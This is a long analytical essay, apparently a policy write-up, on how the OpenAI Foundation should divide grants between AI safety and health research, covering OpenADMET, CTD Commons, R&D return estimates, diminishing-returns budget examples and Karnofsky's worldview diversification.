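The foundation's second science programme addresses a gap in shared data. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. Their model is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold2, which transformed protein structure prediction and is now a common tool in drug discovery.

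OpenADMET is attempting something similar for a different problem. A drug has to reach the right part of the body, stay long enough to work and leave without poisoning the patient. Chemists call the properties that determine this ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. According to the project's paper, *OpenADMET* (2025), more than 90% of the molecules that chemists make during drug discovery fall short of basic standards on the first four. Unexpected ADMET problems cause around 30% of failures in clinical trials.

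The same few proteins cause much of the trouble in every drug project. One of them, the hERG potassium channel, helps the heart keep its rhythm, and a drug that blocks it can have serious cardiac side effects. The paper estimates that 50 to 100 proteins often matter, and that perhaps a few hundred cover most of the problem. Companies working on cancer and malaria both need molecules that don't interact with these proteins, so both would benefit from the same measurements.

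Existing public data is poor. Researchers typically compile it from 20 to 50 papers with different methods. The OpenADMET paper cites a comparison of published results for the same compound and protein, in which values from different papers hardly correlated.

OpenADMET's scientists produce new data in a repeated cycle:

- They test a library of compounds against one of the problem proteins under uniform conditions. For one important family of enzymes this costs less than 40 cents a compound.
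- They train an AI model on the results and find the compounds about which its predictions are least certain.
- They buy or make those compounds, test them and retrain the model.
- They work out the three-dimensional structure of some compounds attached to the protein, to see why those molecules bind.
- They hold back part of the data and invite outsiders to predict it, which gives an honest test of everyone's models.

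By July 2026, two months before the foundation announced its grant, the project had made nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds. That was over ten times as much data as was public before, according to Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026). Anyone can use the results. OpenADMET has posted four models and seven datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and one of its prediction contests drew more than 370 participants.

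A drug company would have two reasons not to pay for this. First, its competitors would benefit as much as it did. Second, its chemists design molecules that avoid the problem proteins, while a good training set needs many molecules that bind to them. The OpenADMET paper argues that, for this second reason, even full access to companies' private records would not be enough.

Companies do share some data, though. Kramer, Ting and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Medicinal Chemistry Absorption, Distribution, Metabolism, Excretion, and Toxicity (ADMET) Rules*, combined ADMET data from three pharmaceutical companies and derived design rules from it. ExpansionRx, a biotechnology company, donated a large unpublished dataset for one of OpenADMET's contests (CDD Vault, *ExpansionRx–OpenADMET Blind Challenge*, 2025). Firms can also use federated learning to train a shared model without showing one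 another their molecules, but according to the OpenADMET paper, such models stay confined to the kinds of chemistry the companies already study.

Apheris, a company that promotes federated learning, says the data needed for further progress is inside drug companies and will stay there. It cites a contest in which a team using carefully selected public data came second of 39, narrowly behind an entry that used private data. Apheris takes this as proof that public data can improve predictions only up to a point. The result could equally mean that public data is already nearly as good as private data, at least for the properties in that contest. Either way, more public data might improve predictions by less than the foundation hopes.

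The larger difficulty for the foundation is that OpenADMET already had funders. OpenADMET (2025) reported that its first funding came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government agency. The Gates Foundation, the Astera Institute and Schrödinger, a company that makes software for drug discovery, contributed later. Probably no company would have paid for the whole dataset, but the agency and the two philanthropies had already paid for a substantial start. The OpenAI Foundation's grant will probably produce more data sooner, but outsiders cannot estimate how much sooner because the foundation has not published the amount.

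### CTD Commons: the files of failed drugs

When a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug, it submits a Common Technical Document, or CTD. The file often runs to thousands of pages and includes manufacturing details, animal tests, clinical trials and correspondence with the agency. The FDA treats most of it as confidential, even for drugs that companies abandoned 20 years ago.

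Large companies have archives of their own filings, while small ones have to hire consultants or guess. Teslo cites an analysis of 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, which found that familiarity with the regulatory process explained between 30% and 55% of large firms' advantage in approval times. AI could widen this gap, because a start-up with no archive has no past filings to train a model on. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, trained a model on its own past reports and says it cut the time needed to write a clinical study report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes.

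As a remedy, Teslo proposed that a fund buy the files of bankrupt biotechnology companies, remove personal details and publish the rest. US bankruptcy courts can approve the sale of such files without the FDA's involvement, and anyone with a serious plan to revive a company's drug could outbid the fund. CTD Commons, the OpenAI Foundation's grantee, has a similar plan. Start-ups, academics and makers of AI tools could use the published files.

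No company has much reason to publish these files itself. A company that still owns its files gains nothing by helping competitors, and a buyer who published them would have nothing left to sell. In one bankruptcy, two complete files sold for $25,000 each, from which Teslo estimated that a first library of 100 would cost about $2.5 million. A much smaller foundation or the US government could have afforded that, so the argument that only a very rich funder can help is weak here. A stronger argument is that nobody else was doing it, since Teslo was still proposing the idea in 2025. CTD Commons looks more neglected than OpenADMET but less certain to work, because OpenADMET has already produced data and CTD Commons still has to show that owners will sell.

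It is harder to argue that the foundation's $40 million for cancer vaccine data at the University of North Carolina (UNC) supports neglected research. Moderna and Merck have taken a personalised vaccine into Phase 3 trials. The National Cancer Institute and the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health have drawn up a plan to speed up such vaccines, with a target of $200 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Hoping to hit a $200M target, NCI and FNIH develop a plan* (2026). The Cancer Research Institute, a nonprofit, has launched an open database on how immune cells respond to treatment. These efforts may not duplicate UNC's direct measurements of tumour fragments, but several wealthy organisations have an interest in getting those measurements made.

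### Coefficient Giving's market-failure argument

Berger and Oehlsen defend Coefficient Giving's funding of both health and AI safety by pointing to market failures. New scientific ideas are global public goods. Because an inventor or a single country captures only part of their value, companies and governments spend too little on them. The shortfall is worse when the main beneficiaries are poor. On this view, philanthropists should look for valuable work that the market does not already reward.

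AI companies have strong reasons to make models more capable but much less reason to apply them to the problems of people who cannot pay. Coefficient Giving therefore funded David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at the University of Washington. His laboratory uses AI to design proteins for specific tasks, such as binding and neutralising a toxin in snake venom. Coefficient Giving's support includes work on vaccines against syphilis and other diseases.

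The OpenAI Foundation is funding Alzheimer's drug design at the institute Baker directs. The methods are similar to those in his snakebite work, but the market is different. Snakebite mostly harms poor farmers in Africa and Asia, whereas Alzheimer's is common in rich countries whose health systems pay for new drugs. The snakebite work is good evidence that AI medicine can be neglected, but it doesn't show that AI drug design for Alzheimer's is neglected.

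Berger and Oehlsen also believe that the most serious market failures in AI concern safety, and they focus most of their AI work on it. They argue that companies and governments underinvest in safety because lower catastrophic risk is a public good, competition pushes companies to cut corners, and governments have been slow to react. So anyone who cites Coefficient Giving in favour of funding health should add that it gives safety priority within AI.

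### The return on research spending

Berger and Oehlsen support their case for science with an estimate that each dollar of research and development (R&D) returns about $14 to society. It comes from Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, who imagine an economy that stops all innovation for one year. The economy saves a year of R&D spending. In exchange it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so it is slightly poorer in every future year. The ratio of benefit to cost is:

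ρ = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the yearly growth in productivity, r is the discount rate, which makes future gains count for less than present ones, and x / y is R&D as a share of national income. For the United States, Jones and Summers take g as 1.8% and R&D as 2.7% of income. With a discount rate of 5%, a permanent 1.8% gain is worth 1.8 / 5 = 36% of a year's income. Dividing 36% by 2.7% gives about $13 in benefits for each dollar spent on R&D.

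The result varies considerably with the assumptions. At a discount rate of 7%, it falls to about $9.50. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, shows that including the new equipment firms need before they can use new ideas raises total costs from 2.7% to 6.7% of national income and lowers the return to $5.30. Other adjustments raise the return, since national income leaves out most of the value of longer lives. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, summarised the study's range as $4 to $20.

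Even the low end is an excellent return, but it is an average for all American R&D. Jones and Summers stress this, and they treat the return on additional spending as a separate question. The average includes successes like the transistor, thousands of failures, and fields as different as software and drugs. A foundation's next grant goes to one project, usually after other funders have taken some of the best ones, so it may return much less than $14. It may also return more if the project is a public good that no one else has funded. A foundation can't tell from the average which is true of OpenADMET.

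The calculation doesn't account for other funders either, because it compares continuing research with stopping it altogether. If a philanthropy funds a trial that a company would have run anyway, total research stays the same, except for whatever the company does with the money it saves. The estimate also leaves out future harm from the misuse of discoveries.

Coefficient Giving does not rely on the average return either. Its staff found even larger returns after counting benefits to other countries, but Berger and Oehlsen say only that the best projects, and efforts to improve research funding in general, meet their standard. The estimate is not a reason to prefer medicine to AI safety, because alignment research is also R&D.

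### What the world spends on safety and on medicine

No one publishes a complete account of AI safety spending. The figures below are the main ones available for 2025 and 2026, plus two for medicine. They cover different periods and partly overlap, so they show only the rough scale of spending.

| Spender | Amount | What the amount includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million, planned in 2025 | One call for technical safety research, without its other AI grants |
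| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Mostly AI risk, with some other causes |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Its own staff, testing and research |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Research grants from the UK government and partners, including OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | All of AI resilience, including biosecurity and children |
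| US National Institutes of Health | About $48 billion a year | Publicly funded research across all of medicine |
| Drug companies worldwide | More than $200 billion a year | R&D on all their products, including trials |

The safety entries total a few hundred million dollars. The main omission is AI laboratories, which do not usually say what they spend on safety. If they employed 1,000 people on it at $1 million each, including computing, that would add $1 billion a year, and the total would still be well under 1% of what the NIH and drug companies spend on medicine. Safety's share would still be small if the laboratories spent several times that much.

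On these totals, safety is far more neglected than medicine, as its advocates say. But the totals compare one narrow problem with all of medicine, while a foundation chooses among specific projects. The world spends enormous sums on drugs but until recently spent very little on open ADMET data, which is why one young project could multiply the public supply tenfold. A neglected area of medicine can have fewer funders than alignment does. It would also have to be important enough to justify the grant, and safety advocates have a strong argument on importance, since they believe the harm at stake could include human extinction.

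Some safety work is also well funded, because companies will pay for safety that helps sell a product. Berger and Oehlsen give the example of self-driving cars, which nobody would buy if they kept crashing. A chatbot that ignores instructions is also a bad product. Companies have less reason to pay for work that slows a release or helps a competitor. The case for philanthropic funding is particularly good for independent testing of companies' models, because a tester who depends on the company for money may hesitate to report bad results.

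Another reader replied to the comment on Mowshowitz's post that only the people who build AI systems, working inside the laboratories, can solve the core problems of safety. If so, the OpenAI Foundation might achieve more through its control of OpenAI than through grants. The argument is somewhat convincing for research that needs access to unreleased models, less so for theoretical work on alignment, for which the UK's Alignment Project found 60 recipients, and not at all for independent testing. How much more money such work could use well is a separate question that affects how to divide a budget.

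New donors will also increase funding for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme alone is large compared with the other philanthropic entries in the table, though much of it is not safety research, and Anthropic's fund could eventually add billions of dollars. A funder that relies on Karnofsky's account of the field in 2016, when it had one other large donor, will overestimate how neglected safety is today.

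Government cuts, however, have made some health research more neglected. In 2025 the White House proposed to cut the NIH's budget by about 40%. Congress refused, and the total stayed roughly level, but the administration cancelled many individual grants. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The United States also closed its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for a large share of the world's work on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis.

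The OpenAI Foundation's two science programmes together come to about 0.5% of one year's NIH budget, so the foundation cannot replace government funding. But it can rescue particular projects, and a good vaccine project that has just lost its only funder is more clearly neglected than most Alzheimer's research. None of the foundation's announced science grants is mainly a response to the cuts in government funding. If it began filling such gaps regularly, it would have to consider whether this would make further cuts easier for politicians.

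### Crediting a grant with the time it saves

Without a grant, the work would usually still happen, but later or on a smaller scale. Suppose a foundation pays $100 million for a medical dataset, and researchers use it to produce health benefits worth $60 million a year for 20 years, until better methods replace it. These benefits total $1.2 billion, or $12 for every dollar spent, but the foundation can claim only the part that would not have happened without its grant.

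Now suppose that a public agency would have paid for the same dataset four years later. Researchers would have had it for the remaining 16 years anyway, so the foundation can claim only the benefit from the first four, which is $240 million, or $2.40 per dollar. It can also claim some credit for whatever the agency does with the $100 million it no longer needs to spend. That could be worth a lot if the agency funds other good research, and nothing if the money goes back to the treasury.

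In practice, the foundation would not know what the agency would do. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the agency would pay in four years and a 50% chance that nobody ever would, the expected credit would be $720 million, halfway between $240 million and $1.2 billion. This result depends mostly on a guess about other people's plans, so a foundation should write down its guess before it makes the grant. It could ask the likely funders about their plans, and check a few years later whether they paid for similar work elsewhere.

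The guess matters a lot for UNC's project. In the foundation's announcement, the geneticist Alex Rubinsteyn said that the gaps in cancer vaccines might take decades to fill under the traditional way of developing treatments. If he is right, the grant deserves credit for far more than four years. But he receives some of the money, and the other efforts on cancer vaccines suggest that someone might have filled at least some of the gaps sooner.

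Safety grants need the same adjustment, but the value of getting a result sooner can be very different. Suppose a foundation pays for a method of detecting deception in AI systems that a government would otherwise have funded four years later. If the first systems dangerous enough to need it arrive in two years, the government's version would be too late for them, and the foundation could claim the full benefit of having the method in time. If an AI company would have developed and published the same method within six months, the grant made it available at most six months sooner.

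## How to divide a budget between safety and health

A foundation that finds good grants in both safety and health must decide how much to give each. Funders try to make their best grants first, so each further dollar spent on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before (diminishing returns). Advocates of safety often argue that it should get the whole budget because a safety grant does more good than a health grant. For that to follow, even the last safety grant on the foundation's list must be better than the first health grant.

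### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the first extra dollar of safety spending does as much good as five dollars of health spending. Suppose also that a health dollar always does 1 unit of good, because medicine is so large that one foundation can hardly exhaust it. The value of a safety dollar starts at 5 and falls as spending grows:

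value of the next safety dollar = 5 / (1 + x / 0.5)

After x billion dollars of new safety spending, another safety dollar is worth 5 / (1 + 2x) units, where a health dollar is worth 1. The first safety dollar is therefore worth 5 units. After $500 million, another is worth 2.5 units, and after $2 billion it is worth 1, the same as a health dollar. Beyond that point, another dollar does more good in health.

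A foundation with $1 billion should therefore spend all of it on safety. A foundation with $5 billion should put $2 billion into safety and $3 billion into health, even though it believes the first dollar spent on safety does five times as much good as a dollar spent on health. This split does as much good as $7 billion of health spending, compared with $6 billion if the foundation spent everything on safety.

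If the first safety dollar is worth 20 health dollars instead of 5, an extra dollar does more good in safety than in health until safety spending reaches $9.5 billion, so the foundation with $5 billion should give nothing to health.

| Budget | If the first safety dollar is worth 5 | If the first safety dollar is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All to safety | All to safety |
| $5 billion | $2 billion to safety, $3 billion to health | All to safety |
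| $25 billion | $2 billion to safety, $23 billion to health | $9.5 billion to safety, $15.5 billion to health |

The right division depends on the size of the fund. Even if an individual donor and the OpenAI Foundation agreed completely about the merits of safety and health, the donor should give only to safety, while the foundation should fund both. Advice that made sense when AI safety received a few million dollars a year may be wrong for a foundation that has committed $25 billion.

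People who think the stakes are far higher in safety could still oppose funding health, even with a budget this large. If the first dollar spent on safety were worth 1,000 spent on health, an extra dollar would do equal good in either area only after about $500 billion had gone to safety, three times the foundation's entire holding at the end of 2025. Someone who believes that safety grants have a real chance of preventing human extinction might accept a ratio like that.

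Because x includes every donor's new spending, in the version that starts at 5, the OpenAI Foundation should add nothing to safety if Anthropic's fund put in $2 billion first. The 0.5 in the formula, which represents how quickly the field runs out of good uses for money, matters even more. Replacing it with 5 moves the crossing from $2 billion to $20 billion, a bigger change than raising the value of the first dollar from 5 to 20.

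### How much safety work can absorb

In March 2026, just after the foundation promised to give at least $1 billion over the next year, David Manheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, argued that it should be spending tens of billions a year. He considered three possible futures for OpenAI:

- The company keeps growing quickly. The foundation's shares then gain value faster than it gives money away, so it should spend much of the gain.
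- The company builds AI that transforms the world. The foundation becomes far richer but its grants matter less, because the world no longer needs them as much.
- The company's value collapses. The foundation should have sold shares while the price was high.

He concluded that in all three, the foundation does better by spending soon. His benchmark was the rule that American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it, but 5% of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year.

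Manheim's argument is much weaker as a case for safety spending. The recipients he names are mainly in global health and poverty, including GiveWell, which recommends charities that save a life for around $5,000, and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. He thinks the foundation should insist that OpenAI itself pay for alignment research. In the LessWrong discussion of *$1 billion is not enough*, he also agreed that giving money away is hard in young fields such as AI safety and much easier in public health. Most of his examples have nothing to do with AI, so following his advice would stretch the foundation's mission well beyond sharing the benefits of AI.

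*How to actually spend billions on AI safety*, a 2026 blog post from The Counterfactual, argues that AI safety can use billions of dollars. It accepts that research cannot absorb that much, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It proposes spending the money on media and politics, where film studios, advertisers and campaign staff already know how to use large budgets. A film on the scale of *Barbie* costs $200–300 million to make and market. A recent documentary about AI risk took $713,480 at the American box office, or roughly 64,000 tickets. In politics, Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. AI companies spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, spent $310,000.

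These figures show that political work on AI safety is tiny compared with what it opposes, but spending billions on it might not lead to better laws. A costly film can fail, and a campaign with so few donors could provoke a backlash. The OpenAI Foundation also could not carry out much of the plan, because American law bars charities of its kind from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying. The super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) would need another donor. The foundation could pay for films, polling and public education if its directors were willing to fund campaigns for rules that might lower the value of its shares.

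*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a list from November 2025, puts rough ceilings on several other uses:

| Use | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|
| Very high salaries to draw AI company staff into safety work | $7 billion a year |
| Public awareness campaigns | $500 million a year |
| Computing for safety researchers | $100 million a year |
| Masks for everyone in the United States | $3 billion, once |
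| US residence permits for foreign safety researchers | $100 million, once |

The yearly items total $7.6 billion, or $600 million without salaries. The salary figure assumes that 50 outstanding people would move for $100 million a year each and 200 junior people for $10 million each. According to the list, this is the most optimistic case, and Meta made offers on that scale without attracting many of the best researchers. The list is meant as a minimum, since better opportunities should appear if funding grows gradually. It also includes rewards for AI systems that report misbehaviour. Funders could spend almost any amount on these, but nobody knows how much that would improve safety.

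Grantmakers are in short supply, as well as money. The Counterfactual estimates that AI safety has 30 to 60 of them. Three, on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, distributed $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million each. At that rate, giving away $1 billion a year would take about 21 people, and $10 billion would take more than 200, several times the size of the whole field. A foundation could train more, but good judgement about research takes years to acquire.

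Some evidence suggests that returns on safety grants have not yet fallen much. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that his team had tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants in a year, while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. This is his team's view of its own work, and nobody can directly measure the impact of most safety grants. If he is right, though, the main limit at that scale was the number of grantmakers, and good projects still lacked funding.

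Sceptics doubt that a new foundation could give money much faster. Tobias Häberli, replying to Manheim, pointed out that Coefficient Giving directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first exceeded $1 billion in a single year in 2025. He suggested that the OpenAI Foundation publish a plan to reach 5% of its assets a year by 2028. Manheim replied that even this was too slow, since OpenAI's leaders expect AGI within a few years, and that the foundation could give through established organisations while it hired its own staff.

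One participant in the LessWrong discussion went further and said it is nearly impossible to give away $10 billion productively. The participant argued that estimates of what charities achieve are poor, and that a foundation without expertise cannot easily tell which experts to hire. Very large grants also attract fraud and mediocre work, which would be especially damaging in AI safety because outsiders already struggle to tell good research from bad. Manheim answered that a funder should accept some waste, because keeping fraud to 0.1% costs far more than keeping it below 10%. Accepting some waste is reasonable in a field like malaria prevention, where a funder can count the nets, but it is riskier in safety research, where a funder may not discover for years that a whole line of work was useless.

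New organisations would raise the limit. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) proposes that the foundation work like a venture studio, an investment firm that develops ideas for companies and then recruits founders to run them. One such firm, Sutter Hill, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. The essay also suggests using the foundation's wealth as a guarantee where capital itself is scarce. For example, the foundation could back insurers that cover hospitals and utilities against AI accidents, or promise to buy a medicine if someone develops it. Such guarantees could use billions with fewer grantmakers. However, if the insurance guarantee rests on OpenAI shares, a serious AI accident could make those shares fall just when the insurers needed the money.

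*Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals* recommends writing detailed plans for large safety projects before the money arrives. This would be a cheap first step and would replace some of the guesses above with budgets.

These estimates suggest that safety work could use several hundred million dollars more each year fairly soon, and perhaps a few billion after some years of building organisations. Tens of billions a year would be hard to justify. But the OpenAI Foundation's announced resilience grants total little more than $130 million, and only part of that is for safety. Even on the cautious estimates, the foundation could spend more on safety without running out of good uses for the money.

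### Turning shares into grants

The foundation's wealth is mostly in shares, and it has little cash. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. Until OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange, the foundation can sell them only in private deals. Even after a listing, selling a very large block quickly would lower the price.

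Other AI donors face the same obstacle. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic going public. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and one year of the giving Berger projects would cover more than 1,000 such grants. Only some of that money would go to safety, but even 5% would be $2 billion a year, enough to change how a foundation should divide its own budget.

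The shortage of cash strengthens the case for safety in the short term. The foundation has about $1 billion to give this year, so it resembles the smallest fund in the worked example, which should spend everything on safety. But it has $25 billion to give over many years, which makes it resemble the largest fund. Which comparison fits better depends on whether new safety researchers and organisations worth funding appear every year. If they do, the foundation can keep funding the best of them, and safety's share of the $25 billion should be larger than the table suggests.

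Some people would rather the foundation kept its shares. Michael Townsend, another commenter on Manheim's post, asked whether grantees would prefer $100 today or $10,000 in six years. Manheim replied that if the shares grew that fast, giving away $20 billion a year from a $150 billion holding would use up only about 13% of the eventual fortune. That figure counts only the first year's gift, and six years of gifts would use up about a quarter. His main point still holds, because the foundation would have more than $11 trillion left, far more than it could spend well.

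According to Manheim, the foundation can sell shares without losing control of OpenAI, because a separate class of shares carries the power to appoint directors.

### If powerful AI arrives soon

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expected this to include ways to prevent Alzheimer's. His optimism about medicine can be used to argue against funding it now.

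Suppose a foundation pays for a drug programme in 2026 that will take 12 years to reach patients. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 and Amodei is right about what follows, scientists could have a better treatment by the time the drug is ready in 2038, even without the grant. Safety work is more urgent, because people need methods for controlling powerful AI when it arrives, and a method that comes five years late may be useless. On this view, the foundation should fund safety first and rely on AI to advance medicine later.

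The argument depends on AI arriving soon, and the foundation's directors may not agree that it will. Sam Altman, one of the directors, expects it to, but Häberli noted that the others' views are much less clear.

It also assumes that a lack of intelligence holds medicine back. Mahajan and Trefethen, who run the foundation's data programme, disagree in part. They observe that AI has recently produced new results in mathematics, where people can check a proof without collecting any data, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in disease to require new observations as well as better models. About 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail. An AI model might propose a new molecule in seconds, but doctors would still have to wait many months to see whether patients who took it lost their memory more slowly.

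Amodei accepts much of this. He names slow experiments and missing data among the limits on AI, which is one reason he predicts 5 to 10 years of rapid progress instead of one year. He also expects AI to shorten trials by finding drugs that work better, since researchers can detect a large effect with fewer patients in less time. That would help trials of treatments more than trials of prevention, where researchers must wait to see who falls ill.

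The argument from timing is therefore strongest against using today's AI to design candidate drugs, because a later model could probably repeat the work better and more cheaply. It is much weaker against collecting data, since better models can make more use of the same measurements. Scientists had been adding structures to the Protein Data Bank since 1971, half a century before AlphaFold2 learned from them. If Amodei is right, a funder that wants to help medicine should spend now on the measurements that future models will need. The foundation's preference for what it calls connected data, which follows a biological process through several steps, fits this advice. Amodei thought better measurement tools would be the key to Alzheimer's.

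Defenders of health grants add that patients are ill now, and those who die in the next ten years will not benefit from a cure that AI produces later. This supports grants that will help patients soon, but much of the Alzheimer's programme will not. Most people live less than ten years after an Alzheimer's diagnosis, so the Arc Institute's causal map will probably come too late for people who already have the disease. The trials of lithium orotate and the shingles vaccine could help some of them, because doctors already know how to give both. The argument favours malaria nets even more strongly, but they fall outside the foundation's mission.

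A short timeline should also change which safety grants a foundation makes. A scholarship for a student who will finish a doctorate in 2031 does little about systems that arrive in 2028, whereas hiring experienced engineers to test models can help within months. AI could also make safety research much cheaper. The November 2025 list of spending ideas described AI agents that do safety research as a future possibility that might absorb almost unlimited money. AI agents now do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so a foundation has reason to reserve some money for computing, provided it can check the agents' work.

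The worked example shows roughly how much timing matters. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI will make a typical health project obsolete before it helps anyone. A health dollar is then worth 0.6 instead of 1. If the first safety dollar is worth 5, the next dollar does as much good in health as in safety once safety has received about $3.7 billion, instead of $2 billion. A foundation with $5 billion should therefore still spend about $1.3 billion on health.

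### Worldview diversification

The argument so far has assumed that a foundation can compare safety and health on a single scale. In *Worldview Diversification*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, proposed a way to divide a budget when it cannot. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to settle, that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be moral, factual or about how to reason under uncertainty. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

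His clearest example compares helping people with helping chickens. By the estimates he used, the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, and campaigns to get hens out of cages could spare 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life were 25% better for two years, the campaigns would provide the equivalent of one year of hen life for a cent. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks that chickens do not suffer in a way that matters morally should conclude that they do none. More research on the campaigns would not settle this disagreement.

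Karnofsky began with the case against splitting the budget. A charity that wants to do the most good on average should not fear failure the way an investor does, because doing no good carries no penalty comparable to bankruptcy. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest and has even a 1% chance of being right, the charity can expect to do the most good by spending its whole budget according to that worldview.

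He thought diversification made sense if the funder was seriously uncertain between worldviews and would face strongly diminishing returns from putting everything behind one. He roughly guessed that in causes such as AI risk, once returns had begun to fall, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. In 2016 he put that point in the tens of millions of dollars a year. The field has grown since, so the figure is out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

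He illustrated the consequence with ten worldviews. A tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview only doubles what a tenth would do there, for a total of 10 units. Giving a tenth to each worldview produces 5 + 9 = 14. Splitting the budget does more good unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

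With only two causes, the advantage is smaller. If returns fall smoothly at the rate Karnofsky guessed, doubling the money for one cause increases its results by about 23%. An even split between safety and health beats giving everything to safety only if safety is less than about 4.3 times as good as health. Giving most of the money to safety and the rest to health could still beat both.

Karnofsky's other main argument is about fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before learning which of them would be rich, they might agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the others should give some of it to each person's most important cause, until returns there start to fall. He guesses that the rich person would achieve half as much for their own favourite cause as they would by spending all the money on it, but everyone else's causes would gain enormously.

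He also gave practical reasons. A funder with experienced staff in several fields can move money quickly if it changes its mind, advise donors who hold different values, and apply lessons from one field to another. But he did not recommend the approach to individuals giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) developed the idea into a procedure for dividing capital among "buckets", each representing a worldview. The size of each bucket would depend on how likely the funder thought the worldview was to be right, how much was at stake if it was, and what holders of different worldviews might agree was fair.

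Coefficient Giving still works this way. Berger and Oehlsen list three worldviews that it funds: speeding up scientific and economic progress, preventing global catastrophes, and improving the health and incomes of the world's poorest people. The third has historically received the most money. Health belongs to two of the three. A malaria vaccine fits the worldview about the poorest people, while AI research on Alzheimer's fits the one about scientific progress. A funder could accept either worldview without the other.

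### Would someone who maximised expected value split the money?

Critics object that a funder trying to do the most good on average has no reason to diversify. They think it should estimate the value of each grant, weighted by the chance that its beliefs are right, and always make the best one available. As the worked example shows, such a funder will often still split its budget because of diminishing returns. Choosing to diversify changes where the money goes only when it funds a cause whose next grant looks worse.

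Suppose the directors of a $5 billion foundation are unsure whether the first dollar spent on safety is worth 5 or 20 dollars spent on health, and think the two equally likely. A director who maximises expected value will use the average, 12.5. With that starting value, an extra dollar for safety is worth more than one for health until safety spending reaches $5.75 billion, so the whole $5 billion goes to safety.

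A foundation that diversifies might instead give each view control of half the money. Directors who believe the figure is 20 would spend their $2.5 billion on safety. Those who believe it is 5 would spend their $2.5 billion on health, because safety would already have more than $2 billion. Health would get half the budget under this rule and nothing under the other, though both rules start from the same beliefs.

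The maximiser has the better argument here, because the directors disagree about a number and averaging is a sensible way to handle that kind of uncertainty. Diversification is easier to defend when people disagree about values, because nobody knows how to average the view that chickens matter with the view that they do not. Karnofsky made a similar point when he doubted whether people could meaningfully compare the good done under different moral views.

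People disagree about how to divide money between safety and health partly because they have different values and partly because they have different beliefs about the facts. Some care most about future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out, while others care most about people alive today. But someone who cares only about people alive today would still want to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2035, because it would kill those people. That person and a safety advocate may differ mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant can reduce the risk. Evidence can help answer both questions, so a funder should move money between the causes as evidence comes in, which would be harder with a fixed share for each.

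The other common objection is that the categories are arbitrary, so a cause's share can change even when nobody has learned anything new about it. If Coefficient Giving divided its money equally among its three worldviews, preventing catastrophes would receive a third. If it merged scientific progress with help for the poorest, because both benefit people alive today, that share would rise to half. If it instead added animal welfare as a fourth worldview, the share would fall to a quarter.

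Karnofsky partly avoids this objection because he never proposed equal shares. Weighting worldviews by plausibility also helps, since merging two worldviews would add their weights together. But the funder still has to choose the weights, and it can choose them to justify grants it already wanted to make. The objection is a good reason to be suspicious of any funder that describes its worldviews only after choosing its grants.

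### A rule for a funder without a fixed cause

Coefficient Giving's mission is to help others as much as it can with the resources it has. That mission sets no priority between malaria and AI, or between people and chickens, so its staff need some rule for choosing among causes. The OpenAI Foundation's stated mission already excludes most of the causes that worldview diversification was designed to compare. Its directors cannot justify giving a share to animal welfare or bed nets on the grounds that some reasonable people think those matter most.

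Directors could still hedge more narrowly, by putting significant money behind both the steering and the sharing readings of the mission if they are unsure which is right. This would justify funding AI research on disease, but not health spending in general. It would not persuade critics such as Mowshowitz, who accept only the steering reading and would see the directors as hedging between their duty and something else.

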